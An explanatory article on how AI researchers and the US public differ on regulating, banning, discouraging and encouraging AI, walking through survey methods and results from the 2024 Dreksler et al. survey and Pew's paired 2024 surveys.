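# How AI researchers and the US public differ on regulating, banning and encouraging advanced AI

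## Who is surveyed and how opinions on AI policy are measured

Opinion surveys on AI policy measure whether people want governments to regulate, ban, slow down, encourage or leave alone advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2018, academics and polling organisations have surveyed both AI researchers, meaning people who publish technical work on AI or machine learning, and the US public, meaning adults living in the United States. Researchers build AI systems and often advise the lawmakers whom the public elects, so a government that follows the advice of one group may be acting against the wishes of the other. The measured gap between the two groups depends on whom pollsters invite, who replies and how the questions are worded.

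### Five policies

Regulating AI means setting rules for building or using it, such as compulsory safety tests. A ban makes some kind of AI illegal. Slowing or discouraging AI leaves it legal but makes development harder or less attractive, for instance with taxes or limits on computing power. Governments can also encourage AI with money or tax relief, or pass no new law.

A person's views on regulating, banning and encouraging AI can't be reduced to one point on a line from "ban" to "encourage", because the policies can be combined. Governments pay for medical research and also forbid the sale of a drug until it has passed trials, and few people see a contradiction. Someone can want both public money for AI and strict rules for it. Someone else may reject both a ban and encouragement and still want regulation, so low support for a ban is not evidence of opposition to rules.

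The timing of a policy and the kind of AI it covers also matter. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave AI researchers and the US public the same list of policies in 2024, with separate statements for regulating now and for waiting until the systems exist or soon will. The list covered only AI with subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. Other pollsters have asked about frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, or about superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. A person may support both a ban on superintelligence and government encouragement of AI in hospitals.

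### Reaching AI researchers

Nobody keeps a full register of AI researchers, so survey teams make their own lists, usually from the names on papers at the field's leading conferences, and e-mail invitations. Dreksler and colleagues wrote to a random 10,550 of the researchers who had published in 2022 at five such conferences or in one journal. Of the 9,407 who received the message, 582 (6.2%) took part, even though a $50 voucher was on offer.

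Earlier surveys had higher response rates: 21% for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 20% (524 of 2,652 authors) for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 15% for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A rate of around 10% is normal for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people, as the 2024 one did.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose 40% of the researchers who reply favour a policy, compared with 50% of those who don't reply. With a 6% response rate, the true share is 49.4%, so the survey figure is 9.4 points too low. With a 20% response rate, the true share is 48%, and the figure is still 8 points too low. More than tripling the response rate reduces the error by only 1.4 points because the error depends mostly on the ten-point difference of opinion, which the survey team can't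 observe.

Researchers with strong views may be more likely to respond, which survey teams can partly address by keeping the specific topic out of the invitation. Dreksler and colleagues revealed only that their survey was about AI. Teams can also compare respondents with non-respondents on publicly available facts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. The 2017 team found only small differences in seniority, citation count, gender and country of origin. These results are mildly reassuring, though a researcher's citation count is a weak guide to their opinion of a ban.

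The Pew Research Center surveyed both AI experts and the US public for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Very few experts answered its first e-mails, so Pew rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic and, after a small experiment, added a 25-dollar gift card. It had 7,933 addresses and eventually got answers from 1,013 experts. Emphasising the topic probably helps recruitment, but it may also attract the people who care most about it.

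Pew's "AI experts" are a broader group than AI researchers. They all live in the United States and presented or published at at least one of 21 conferences, which included NeurIPS, one of the main technical meetings, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and gatherings on ethics, law and government. Of the researchers in the 2024 survey, 45% live in North America, 33% in Europe and 18% in Asia. Most work or study at universities, and 42% of those who gave an academic rank were PhD students. Comparing these researchers with American adults therefore can't separate the effects of profession from those of nationality and, to some extent, age. The comparison also doesn't show what the people building frontier AI think, so Dreksler and colleagues suggest surveying them specifically.

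### Reaching the public

Pollsters have a nearly complete list of American adults to sample from, because almost everyone has a home address. Pew recruits its probability panel (a standing group of survey-takers chosen by random sampling) from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It writes to a random sample of households and asks for the adult with the next birthday to take part. Of the 5,961 panel members Pew approached for its 2024 survey on AI, 5,410 (91%) responded. The response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts everyone who ignored the original letter or later left the panel.

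Refusal is a problem in surveys of the public too, but pollsters can partly correct for it by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population described by the census and other official sources. If graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.8 of an answer and everyone else's as 1.2. Weighting can't correct for differences within a category, such as graduates who take surveys being fonder of technology than graduates who don't. There is no reliable count of how many AI experts are women or work in industry, so Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who replied.

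Many polls instead use an opt-in sample of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their 825 American adults this way, through the online platform Prolific, and matched them to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They did not match on education, and about 57% of those who answered the education question had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. Pew Research Center (2020) called failure to adjust for education a disqualifying fault in national election polls, but it is less clear how much it matters for questions about AI.

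Opt-in samples are less accurate on average than probability-based panels. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three samples of each type against 28 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, which overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points. Part of the error comes from bogus respondents, who rush through surveys for the money and tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. (Dreksler and colleagues screened for inattention by telling people to select the wrong year; 12 failed.) Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's work on methods, acknowledges in its *Q&A* on bogus respondents that the two types of poll may still give similar results for the opinion of all adults. The errors are worst for young adults and for rare behaviours.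 An opt-in poll can therefore show roughly where the public stands on an AI ban, but a finding that 6% hold some startling view would be suspect.

### Agreement scales and forced choice

On an agreement scale, respondents read a statement such as "governments should ban this kind of AI" and pick an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Dreksler and colleagues scored the answers from -2 to 2, with "neither agree nor disagree" at zero, and offered "I don't know" separately. The midpoint suits someone who has considered the question and leans neither way, while "I don't know" suits someone with no opinion, though people probably sometimes use them interchangeably. The team's percentages include both answers in the total, so 31% agreeing with a ban doesn't mean that 69% oppose it. Averages leave out the "I don't know" answers, and an average near zero can mean either that most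 people are indifferent or that supporters and opponents cancel each other out.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of several options. Pew used this format to ask whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The format shows people's priorities, which an agreement scale can hide because respondents can agree with every statement. But it also groups together people with different views, since someone who wants slightly stricter privacy rules and someone who wants every large AI project shut down can both choose "not far enough".

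Agreement scales are also open to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they see. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and it is better to ask respondents to choose between alternative statements. Because nearly all the researchers are highly educated, acquiescence alone could make the public look keener than them on a ban. Opposite statements can help check for this. Acquiescence should raise agreement with both "governments should encourage this" and "governments should discourage this", so if the public agrees more than researchers do with one and less with the other, acquiescence alone can't explain the difference.

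Wording can matter more than format. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% favoured it when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Questions about AI often include similar additions, such as references to extinction or competition with China, so two polls on the same policy can differ widely because of wording alone.

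### Direction and strength

Two groups differ in direction when one leans towards a policy and the other leans against it, and in strength when both lean the same way but one leans more firmly. The size of the gap between them is not enough to tell which kind of difference it is, as the invented figures below show.

| Statement (invented) | Public: agree / disagree | Researchers: agree / disagree | Difference |
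|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should report AI accidents | 75% / 10% | 55% / 25% | in strength |
| Governments should halt AI development | 50% / 30% | 30% / 50% | in direction |

In both rows, the public's agreement is 20 points higher than the researchers'. More people in each group would support a law on reporting accidents than oppose it, so any dispute would be over details. On a halt, the two groups lean in opposite directions, so a government would have to go against one of them. If 42% of a group agree and 40% disagree, the group is split, and the two-point gap is too small to show that it leans differently from another group.

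### What the margin of error covers

Whether two points mean anything depends partly on the number of people asked. In the 2024 survey, each respondent saw a random seven of fourteen statements, so only 383 members of the public rated the statement on a government ban, and 31% of them agreed. The usual formula for the margin of error, at the 95% level of confidence, gives

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 383) ≈ 0.046,

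or about 4.6 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many random samples of 383 people from the same population, about 95 in every 100 would give a figure within roughly that distance of the true one. The margin on a gap between two groups is wider than either group's own. Pew gives 1.6 points for its public sample and 3.1 for its experts, which combine to about 3.5.

These calculations cover only random sampling error. Refusal to take part, people missing from the list and slanted wording all add error that the formula omits. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to the 383 respondents, because they came from an opt-in sample. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as calling a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading". The 4.6 points are best read as the error that a random sample of the same size would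 have, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A poll's real uncertainty is larger than its reported margin of error. Election polls give some idea of how much larger because, unlike polls on AI policy, they can be checked against an actual result. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Morris concludes that a reported margin of 3 points is closer to 6 in practice. Polls on AI policy don't have to guess who will turn out to vote, so the doubling may not apply exactly to them.

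### Few matched questions

The best way to compare the groups is to ask both the same question in the same words, but few survey teams have done this for AI policy. Besides the 2024 survey and Pew's pair, a recent example is *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), which asked 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Most people in both groups were against this, but the majority was much larger among the public (90%) than among practitioners (64%). The sample was small, mostly European, and recruited through university mailing lists, social media and an online exchange for survey-takers, so it is weak evidence about Americans.

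Most comparisons use one survey of researchers and a separate survey of the public. The questions are worded differently and sometimes concern different kinds of AI, and the surveys may be conducted a year or more apart. Any of these differences can make the gap in opinion between the two groups look larger or smaller than it is.

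## The 2024 survey that gave both groups the same list of policies

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults to rate the same statements about AI policy. The options included banning, discouraging, regulating and encouraging AI development, as well as taking no action. Because both groups saw the same wording, differences in wording can't explain the gaps between their answers. The groups differed most on regulating immediately and on discouraging development. They were close on encouragement, and most people in both groups rejected government inaction.

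Every statement was about hypothetical AI with subjective experience, though, not advanced AI in general. A researcher who doubts that any machines feel pain may see no point in regulating such machines and still want strict rules for chatbots. The results are good evidence of how the groups differ when they answer an identical question, but weaker evidence of what either group wants done with the AI that companies already sell.

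### What respondents had in mind

Under the team's definition, a phone that recognises its owner's face has subjective experience only if there is "something it is like" to be the phone; processing images isn't enough. Respondents saw this definition before the questions that depended on it and could reread it by hovering over the term.

Most respondents doubted that an AI system with subjective experience existed yet. About half of each group estimated the probability of such a system at three dates. The researchers' median answers (the middle ones when all answers are put in order) were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. The other half named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the median in both groups was 2050. The public's median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%, compared with 10% for researchers.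 Overall, the two groups were rating policies for something they expected at roughly the same time.

However, respondents may not all have been imagining the same thing. Before giving its definition, the team asked some of them which capacities a being needs in order to be conscious. Only 53% of the researchers and 51% of the public picked subjective experience, although many philosophers think being conscious simply means having subjective experience. Emphasis also affected the answers. When the team asked some of the researchers specifically about AI that can suffer, their median probability for 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience, even though the definition of subjective experience also mentions pain. People might well have rated the policies differently if the statements had said "AI that can suffer".

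### How the survey worked

The survey used fourteen statements: six about governments, six about AI developers, and two about whether AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous or more moral than AI without it. Because each respondent saw only seven, about 265 researchers and 385 members of the public rated each statement.

The survey had four blocks of questions, which covered policy statements, forecasts, how anyone could tell whether an AI has subjective experience, and how people ought to treat an AI that does. Answering questions about legal protection for AI may affect how people then respond to a proposed ban. The survey presented the blocks in random order, so any such effect should be about equal in the two groups. The public took a median of 18 minutes and the researchers 30, partly because the researchers had extra questions at the end.

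The statements about governments don't name a country, so researchers outside the US and members of the US public may have been thinking of different governments. The statements also don't define "regulation", which could mean rules that protect people from the AI or rules that protect the AI itself.

### Answers on government policy

The table shows the share of each group that "somewhat" or "strongly" agreed or disagreed with each statement. The rest chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

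| Governments should... | US public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ban development and deployment | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
| discourage development and deployment | 41% / 27% | 24% / 55% |
| pass regulation now | 66% / 17% | 41% / 40% |
| pass regulation only once such systems exist or soon will | 40% / 38% | 38% / 43% |
| encourage development and deployment | 24% / 48% | 29% / 39% |
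| do nothing, now or in the future | 13% / 70% | 11% / 78% |

The two groups differed most on regulating now. Two-thirds of the public were in favour, and 38% of all the public who rated the statement agreed strongly. Researchers were almost evenly split, and only 10% agreed strongly. Only 3% of the public and 4% of researchers said that they didn't know, which is a little surprising because most respondents thought that what would be regulated didn't exist.

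More members of the public supported than opposed the government discouraging the development of advanced AI by taxing research or refusing to fund it. Among researchers, more than twice as many opposed this as supported it.

In both groups, more people opposed a ban than supported it. Among researchers, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than four to one, and 40% disagreed strongly. The public were more evenly divided, with 31% in favour, 41% against, 21% in the middle and 7% unsure. Support has been much higher in other American samples. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reported that between 61.5% and 69.5% backed a ban on developing sentience in AI.

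Neither group wanted governments to encourage these systems. Researchers were slightly more supportive, though 28% of them chose the midpoint, a larger share than for any other statement about governments. Having governments do nothing was the least popular option in both groups. Researchers rejected it slightly more often than the public did, so their opposition to a ban doesn't mean they oppose all government action.

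One of the two statements about regulation calls for it now, and the other calls for it only once the systems exist or are about to, "but not before". On a strict reading, only someone who thinks such systems are already here or very close could consistently agree with both. Among researchers, 41% backed regulating now and 38% backed waiting, which together roughly equal the 78% who rejected doing nothing. This would fit a group that mostly accepts regulation but disagrees about when it should start, although the published tables don't show how many people agreed with both statements.

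Among the public, support for the two statements adds up to more than 100%, so at least about 5% must have agreed with both. The overlap is far larger for a similar pair of statements about developers. 85% of the public agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, and 60% agreed that they should do so only once such systems exist or soon will. At least 44% of the public must therefore have agreed with both, as must at least 18% of researchers. Many people probably overlooked the word "only" or treated both statements as ways of saying that safeguards are good, which makes the figures for waiting the least reliable in the table.

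A greater tendency among the public to agree with whatever they saw can't by itself explain the differences between the groups, because the public agreed more often than researchers with discouraging AI (41% to 24%) but less often with encouraging it (24% to 29%). Only 6% of the public agreed that developers should never adopt any safeguards, so at most about 6% can have been agreeing with everything. Even if all of them were, and no researchers were, that would explain no more than 6 points of the 17-point gap in support for a ban. A milder tendency to agree when in doubt could explain a few more.

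### From percentages to effect sizes

Percentages combine "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" into one answer. Average scores on the scale from -2 to 2 distinguish them, and also let readers compare the gap between the groups with the disagreement within each one. A half-point gap matters more when nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer than when each group's answers span the whole scale.

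The calculation for a ban goes as follows. The public's average was -0.13 and the researchers' was -0.91, so the gap is

-0.13 - (-0.91) = 0.78 points.

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. It was 1.37 for the public and 1.20 for researchers. To combine the two, square each one, weight it by the number of people who gave a rating (minus one), average the results and take the square root:

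√[(356 × 1.37² + 248 × 1.20²) / 604] ≈ 1.30.

Dividing the gap by this figure gives an effect size of 0.60 (0.78 / 1.30). The average member of the public was therefore 0.6 standard deviations more supportive of a ban than the average researcher.

For encouragement, the average rating was -0.47 among the public and -0.22 among researchers. The gap of 0.25 points, divided by the combined standard deviation of 1.29, gives an effect size of about 0.19, less than a third of the effect size for a ban. Psychologists often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If we picked one member of the public and one researcher at random from those who gave a rating, the member of the public would rate a ban higher 56% of the time, the researcher would rate it higher 23% of the time, and they would otherwise give the same answer. On encouragement, the researcher would give the higher rating 45% of the time and the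 member of the public 34%.

| Governments should... | Public, average | Researchers, average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass regulation now | 0.81 | -0.09 | 0.70 |
| discourage | 0.30 | -0.53 | 0.65 |
| ban | -0.13 | -0.91 | 0.60 |
| encourage | -0.47 | -0.22 | 0.19 |
| do nothing | -0.99 | -1.17 | 0.15 |
| pass regulation only once such systems exist or soon will | 0.01 | -0.10 | 0.09 |

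Discouraging development is the only one of the six policies on which the two groups clearly lean in opposite directions. The public's average is above zero, the researchers' is below it, and both are too far from zero for chance to be a likely explanation. The gap is slightly larger on regulating now, but there the public are in favour and researchers are split, with an average indistinguishable from neutral.

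The public's average response to a ban is also indistinguishable from neutral, even though opponents outnumbered supporters by ten percentage points. Just over half of the public's supporters agreed strongly, while just under half of the opponents disagreed strongly, and this difference partly offset the opponents' larger numbers. By percentages, both groups lean against a ban, the public slightly and the researchers heavily.

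Both groups' averages were lower for a ban than for discouragement, by 0.43 points among the public and 0.38 among researchers. Researchers are more opposed than the public to restricting these systems at all, and the gap is about as wide for discouragement as for a ban, so they don't seem to have a special objection to prohibition.

The researchers' averages are below zero for all six policies, though for regulating now, regulating later and encouraging, the difference from zero could be due to chance. Still, researchers as a group did not favor any of the listed government policies on AI with subjective experience, while the public favored regulating it now and, less firmly, discouraging it.

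### Which gaps could be chance

The team compared the two groups on 80 questions across the survey. Researchers in many fields call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the two groups had the same average. With 80 comparisons, about four would pass that test by chance even if the groups had the same average on every question.

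To guard against this, Dreksler and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 80, the next by 79 and so on, and counts a difference as significant only if the result is below 0.05. The gap on encouragement had a p-value of 0.021, which would normally count as significant. But it was 47th in the order, so it was multiplied by 34, giving 0.714, far above 0.05.

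The gaps between researchers and the public on regulating AI now, discouraging it and banning it were still clearly statistically significant after the correction, but those on encouraging it, waiting to regulate it and doing nothing were not.

A difference that fails the correction may still be real, because the correction is strict and can easily miss small differences. Without the correction, the gap on encouragement has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.45 points, which excludes zero but includes gaps too small to matter. Researchers are probably somewhat less opposed to encouragement than the public, but the difference is unlikely to be nearly as large as the one on a ban.

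### What developers should do

The two groups also leaned in opposite directions on the statements about developers. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. On whether developers should actively try to build such AI, 27% of the public agreed and 46% disagreed, compared with 41% and 33% of researchers.

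The public's answers on "never build" are nearly the reverse of their answers on a government ban, which 31% supported and 41% opposed. Some people apparently think companies shouldn't build these systems but don't want the law to stop them, just as people commonly think it's wrong to lie to friends but don't want it to be illegal. Asking people whether AI developers *should* build something may therefore overstate support for a law against it.

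Both groups supported safeguards from developers more than regulation by governments. Immediate safeguards had the support of 85% of the public and 68% of researchers, 19 and 27 points more than immediate regulation. Strong agreement was also much more common among the public (63%) than among researchers (36%). These results are hard to interpret because the statement mentions avoiding "harms and risks" without saying what they are or who might suffer them, and almost nobody is against avoiding harm. But they suggest that many researchers who wouldn't back immediate regulation are still concerned about the technology. These researchers may prefer precautions that developers design for themselves.

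Most of both groups rejected the idea that developers should do nothing (80% of the public and 77% of researchers). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant after the correction.

### Danger and safeguards

In both groups, more people agreed than disagreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. The public leaned further towards agreement, with 59% agreeing and 14% disagreeing, compared with 46% and 25% of researchers, and this difference remained after the correction. Neither group had a settled view on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people. Of the fourteen statements, this one drew the most "I don't know" answers, from 10% of the public and 13% of researchers.

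A short experiment in the same survey shows how much views can depend on a project's details. The team asked respondents to imagine working for a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model may have subjective experience. A randomly chosen third read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the model less likely, another third read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. Everyone then said whether they supported the project.

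| The company's safeguards | US public: support / oppose | AI researchers: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 42% / 34% | 54% / 20% |
| In place | 48% / 30% | 56% / 18% |
| None | 21% / 60% | 22% / 56% |

Support was about one point higher on the five-point scale when the company had safeguards than when it had none. Researchers and the public differed by only 0.29 points. When the company had no safeguards, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Researchers who read nothing about safeguards were about as supportive as those who read that the company had them, perhaps because they assumed that any serious company would have them.

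The experiment concerned one company's project rather than a law, so it can't show that safeguards would make a ban less popular. It does suggest that a respondent who picks "somewhat agree" on an AI policy statement with few details has assumed many of them, and might answer very differently if the details were different.

People may support regulating these systems because they fear what the AI might do to people, because they are concerned for the AI, or because they are cautious about new technology in general. Dreksler and colleagues say that their results can't separate these motives. The survey's best clue is the experiment on safeguards, though it is weak evidence. The safeguards protected only the AI and had a large effect on responses, which points towards concern for the AI, but "no safeguards" may also have made the company sound reckless in general. Similar shares of the public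 (43%) and researchers (46%) agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, and the difference is well within the range of chance. Concern for AI welfare therefore doesn't obviously explain why the public is so much keener on regulation.

### Differences within each group

The team also checked whether age, gender, religion, politics and use of AI tools predicted people's answers. Members of the public who used generative AI more often were more supportive of encouraging AI with subjective experience and more opposed to banning or discouraging it. Those further to the political right were less supportive of regulating now and more willing to have governments do nothing. More religious people were more supportive of both regulation and bans. Women were generally more opposed than men to developing AI with subjective experience.

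Fewer patterns appeared among researchers. Those who used generative AI more often were more likely to want developers to try to build these systems, but frequency of use did not predict their views on any government policy. More religious researchers were more supportive of government encouragement. Women were more likely than men to support regulating now, but also more likely to support no regulation at all. These two results seem inconsistent, probably because the sample included only 52 women, and only about half of them would have rated any one statement.

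All of these results are exploratory. The team did not correct them for the number of tests, so some of them are probably flukes.

### Who the researchers were

Of the researchers, 78% worked or studied at universities or colleges, and 17.5% (94 people) worked in industry. About 47 industry researchers would have rated each statement, and the published results don't show how many of them worked at frontier companies or how their answers compared with those of academics. Outsiders won't be able to work this out from the data the team plans to share, because the team has removed all professional and demographic details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

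The researchers' backgrounds also differ from those of the American public. 15% were born in North America and 49% in Asia. Men make up 85% of the researchers and 48% of the public sample. About 68% of the researchers were 35 or younger, compared with 32% of the public, and 54% used generative AI at least once a day, compared with 19%. Any of these differences could explain part of the gaps in the tables.

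Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, so the gap in support for a ban could reflect who chose to reply. For all invited researchers to match the public's 31% support, about 32% of those who didn't reply would have to favour a ban, more than double the 15% among those who did. That is possible, but it is a very large difference to expect when the survey invitation mentioned only AI. The much smaller gap on encouragement could easily have disappeared or grown if the other researchers had answered.

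The survey's timing is a more serious limit on what it can show about current opinion. The answers date from May 2024, and the team drew the researchers from people who had published in 2022, so anyone who entered the field later could not be included. The questionnaire gave "Google Bard/Gemini" as an example of a current AI system. Many respondents had probably never thought about how to govern AI that has subjective experience before the survey, and people tend to give less stable answers on unfamiliar subjects. A repeat survey could show different levels of support in both groups, and there is no strong reason to assume that both would have changed by the same amount.

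## Pew's paired surveys: similar worry about weak regulation

AI researchers were much less keen than the public on immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, but when the Pew Research Center asked about the AI that people already use, it found a much smaller gap between the public and a broader group of experts. In 2024, 58% of American adults and 56% of AI experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. However, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of adults.

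### Who Pew's experts were

The public survey ran from 12 to 18 August 2024 and covered 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel. The survey of 1,013 AI experts ran from 14 August to 31 October. Both closed before the presidential election that November, so respondents answered questions about "the U.S. government" while Joe Biden was president.

Pew Research Center found its experts by taking names from the published papers of technical conferences such as NeurIPS and AAAI. For conferences without proceedings, Pew used the list of speakers, so people could qualify without having published research. Pew removed people who lived abroad, which left 8,377 names, and found e-mail addresses for 95% of them. Those who opened the survey had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related "in any way" to AI. This check excluded only 29 people.

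About 13% of the experts Pew e-mailed took part, roughly twice the response rate in the 2024 survey of researchers. Pew also defined experts more broadly, and it is hard to say whether a survey of machine-learning researchers alone would have found more or less worry about weak regulation. Pew's list includes FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, whose speakers often study the harm that AI does and may be keener on rules than people who train models. But it also includes trade events such as the AI Summit New York, where some speakers presumably have AI products to sell.

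### Too far or not far enough

Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether people were more concerned that the government would "go too far regulating" the use of AI in the United States or "not go far enough regulating its use". Respondents could also say they weren't sure. Pew varied the order of the two main answers so that neither gained an advantage from coming first.

| More concerned that the government will... | US adults | AI experts |
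|---|---|---|
| not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| go too far | 21% | 28% |
| Not sure | 21% | 16% |

The two-point gap on "not far enough" is well within the combined margin of error of about 3.5 points, but the seven-point gap on "too far" is outside it. Excluding people who weren't sure, 73% of adults and 67% of experts worried more about too little regulation than too much.

(In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) give the "not sure" figures as 21% for experts and 16% for adults. This must be a slip, because the experts' answers would then add up to 105%.)

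Of the adults surveyed, 28% had heard nothing about chatbots like ChatGPT, compared with fewer than 1% of experts. It's a bit surprising, then, that only 21% of the adults were unsure whether the government would regulate AI too much or too little. Many of those who picked a side may have been expressing a general view of technology companies or government rather than an opinion about AI rules.

Political parties differed more than adults and experts did. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 64% worried more about too little regulation, as did 55% of Republicans and Republican leaners.

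Pew asked about regulating the *use* of AI. Rules on use might cover how a bank decides who gets a loan, or whether a company may imitate someone's voice. A person can want many more such rules and still oppose any limit on developing more capable systems. The result is therefore good evidence that both groups expected too little oversight of everyday AI, but weak evidence of whether either would support slowing down or banning frontier AI.

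### Little confidence in government or companies

Pew also asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Confidence | Government: adults | Government: experts | Companies: adults | Companies: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7% | 13% | 8% | 16% |
| Some | 22% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
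| Not too much or none | 62% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Not sure | 9% | 3% | 8% | 1% |

Most adults and most experts had little or no confidence in either the government or companies. The public was more negative about the government, mainly because 21% of adults had no confidence in it at all, compared with 9% of experts. The shares with little or no confidence in companies differed by only four points, barely more than the margin of error.

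Experts' confidence in companies depended heavily on where they worked. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of those at colleges or universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Academic experts were about as wary of companies as the public was. Company employees may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The two groups of experts had similar views of the government, so those in industry weren't just more trusting in general.

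The split also means the overall figure for experts depends on who replied. If half the experts had worked at universities and half at companies, about 50% would have lacked confidence in companies, rather than 55%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so its figure does not correct for this.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government (70% to 54%), but the two groups were about equally likely to lack confidence in companies (60% and 59%). Some Republicans may have been judging the Biden administration rather than the government's ability to regulate AI under any president. If so, the gap could have narrowed or reversed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

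People can worry about weak regulation and also doubt the regulator. At least 20% of adults must have done both, since 58% worried about too little regulation and 62% had little or no confidence in the government. Someone who expects officials to write ineffective rules has good reason to answer "not far enough", but may see little point in giving those officials more power. That answer therefore doesn't necessarily indicate support for a new government agency.

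### Far apart on AI's benefits

The two groups' similar answers on regulation stand out because Pew Research Center found such large differences between them elsewhere.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
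| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
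| Would like more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

The largest gap in the table, 52 points, is on personal benefit. Uncertainty explains part of it, because 33% of adults weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. But adults were also almost twice as likely to expect harm as benefit, while experts were five times as likely to expect benefit as harm.

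The experts were more optimistic than the public about jobs overall, but not about every occupation. In both groups, 73% thought AI would reduce the number of cashiers, and about half thought the same of software engineers. Experts were far more likely than the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% to 33%), probably because they trusted self-driving vehicles more. Among experts, 51% thought AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of adults.

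Despite their general enthusiasm about AI, experts were more pessimistic than the public about its effects on elections and news. Among experts, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on elections over the next 20 years, compared with 50% of adults. For the news people get, the figures were 56% and 50%.

Among US adults, 35% thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. The expert figure is high for a group in which three-quarters expected to benefit from AI, and it suggests that many of the optimists were not dismissing the risks.

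### Why people who disagree about AI can agree on regulation

Worry about weak regulation extended beyond the minority of experts who disliked AI. Since 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them and 56% worried more about too little regulation, at least 32% must have given both answers. So more than half of the experts who worried about weak regulation also expected AI to do them more good than harm.

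Optimism about AI is compatible with worry about weak regulation, because a technology can do more good than harm overall while some of the harm is still avoidable. An expert who expects AI to improve medical diagnosis can also want rules against using it to impersonate people, and such rules would take away very little of the benefit. Enthusiasts may have an extra reason to want regulation if they think a serious accident would turn the public against AI.

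Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts. One, who worked at a non-profit organisation, wanted only limited regulation so that the country could innovate and compete, but also said that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild". The interviews don't represent experts as a whole.

The two groups may also have reached the same answer for different reasons. Job loss was a major concern for 56% of adults but 25% of experts, while most people in both groups worried about inaccurate information. A law requiring labels on AI-generated videos might satisfy many experts but leave many other Americans just as worried, because it wouldn't protect their jobs. The groups' agreement that the government is doing too little is therefore weak evidence that they would support the same bill.

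### What "not far enough" leaves open

People who answer "not far enough" are comparing the regulation they want with the regulation they expect. Suppose regulation is rated from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban). If the government seemed likely to stop at 2, a member of the public who wants 8 and an expert who wants 4 would both say "not far enough". If it seemed likely to reach 6, the member of the public would still say "not far enough", but the expert would say "too far". The two groups could therefore agree while regulation is light and start to disagree as it becomes stricter.

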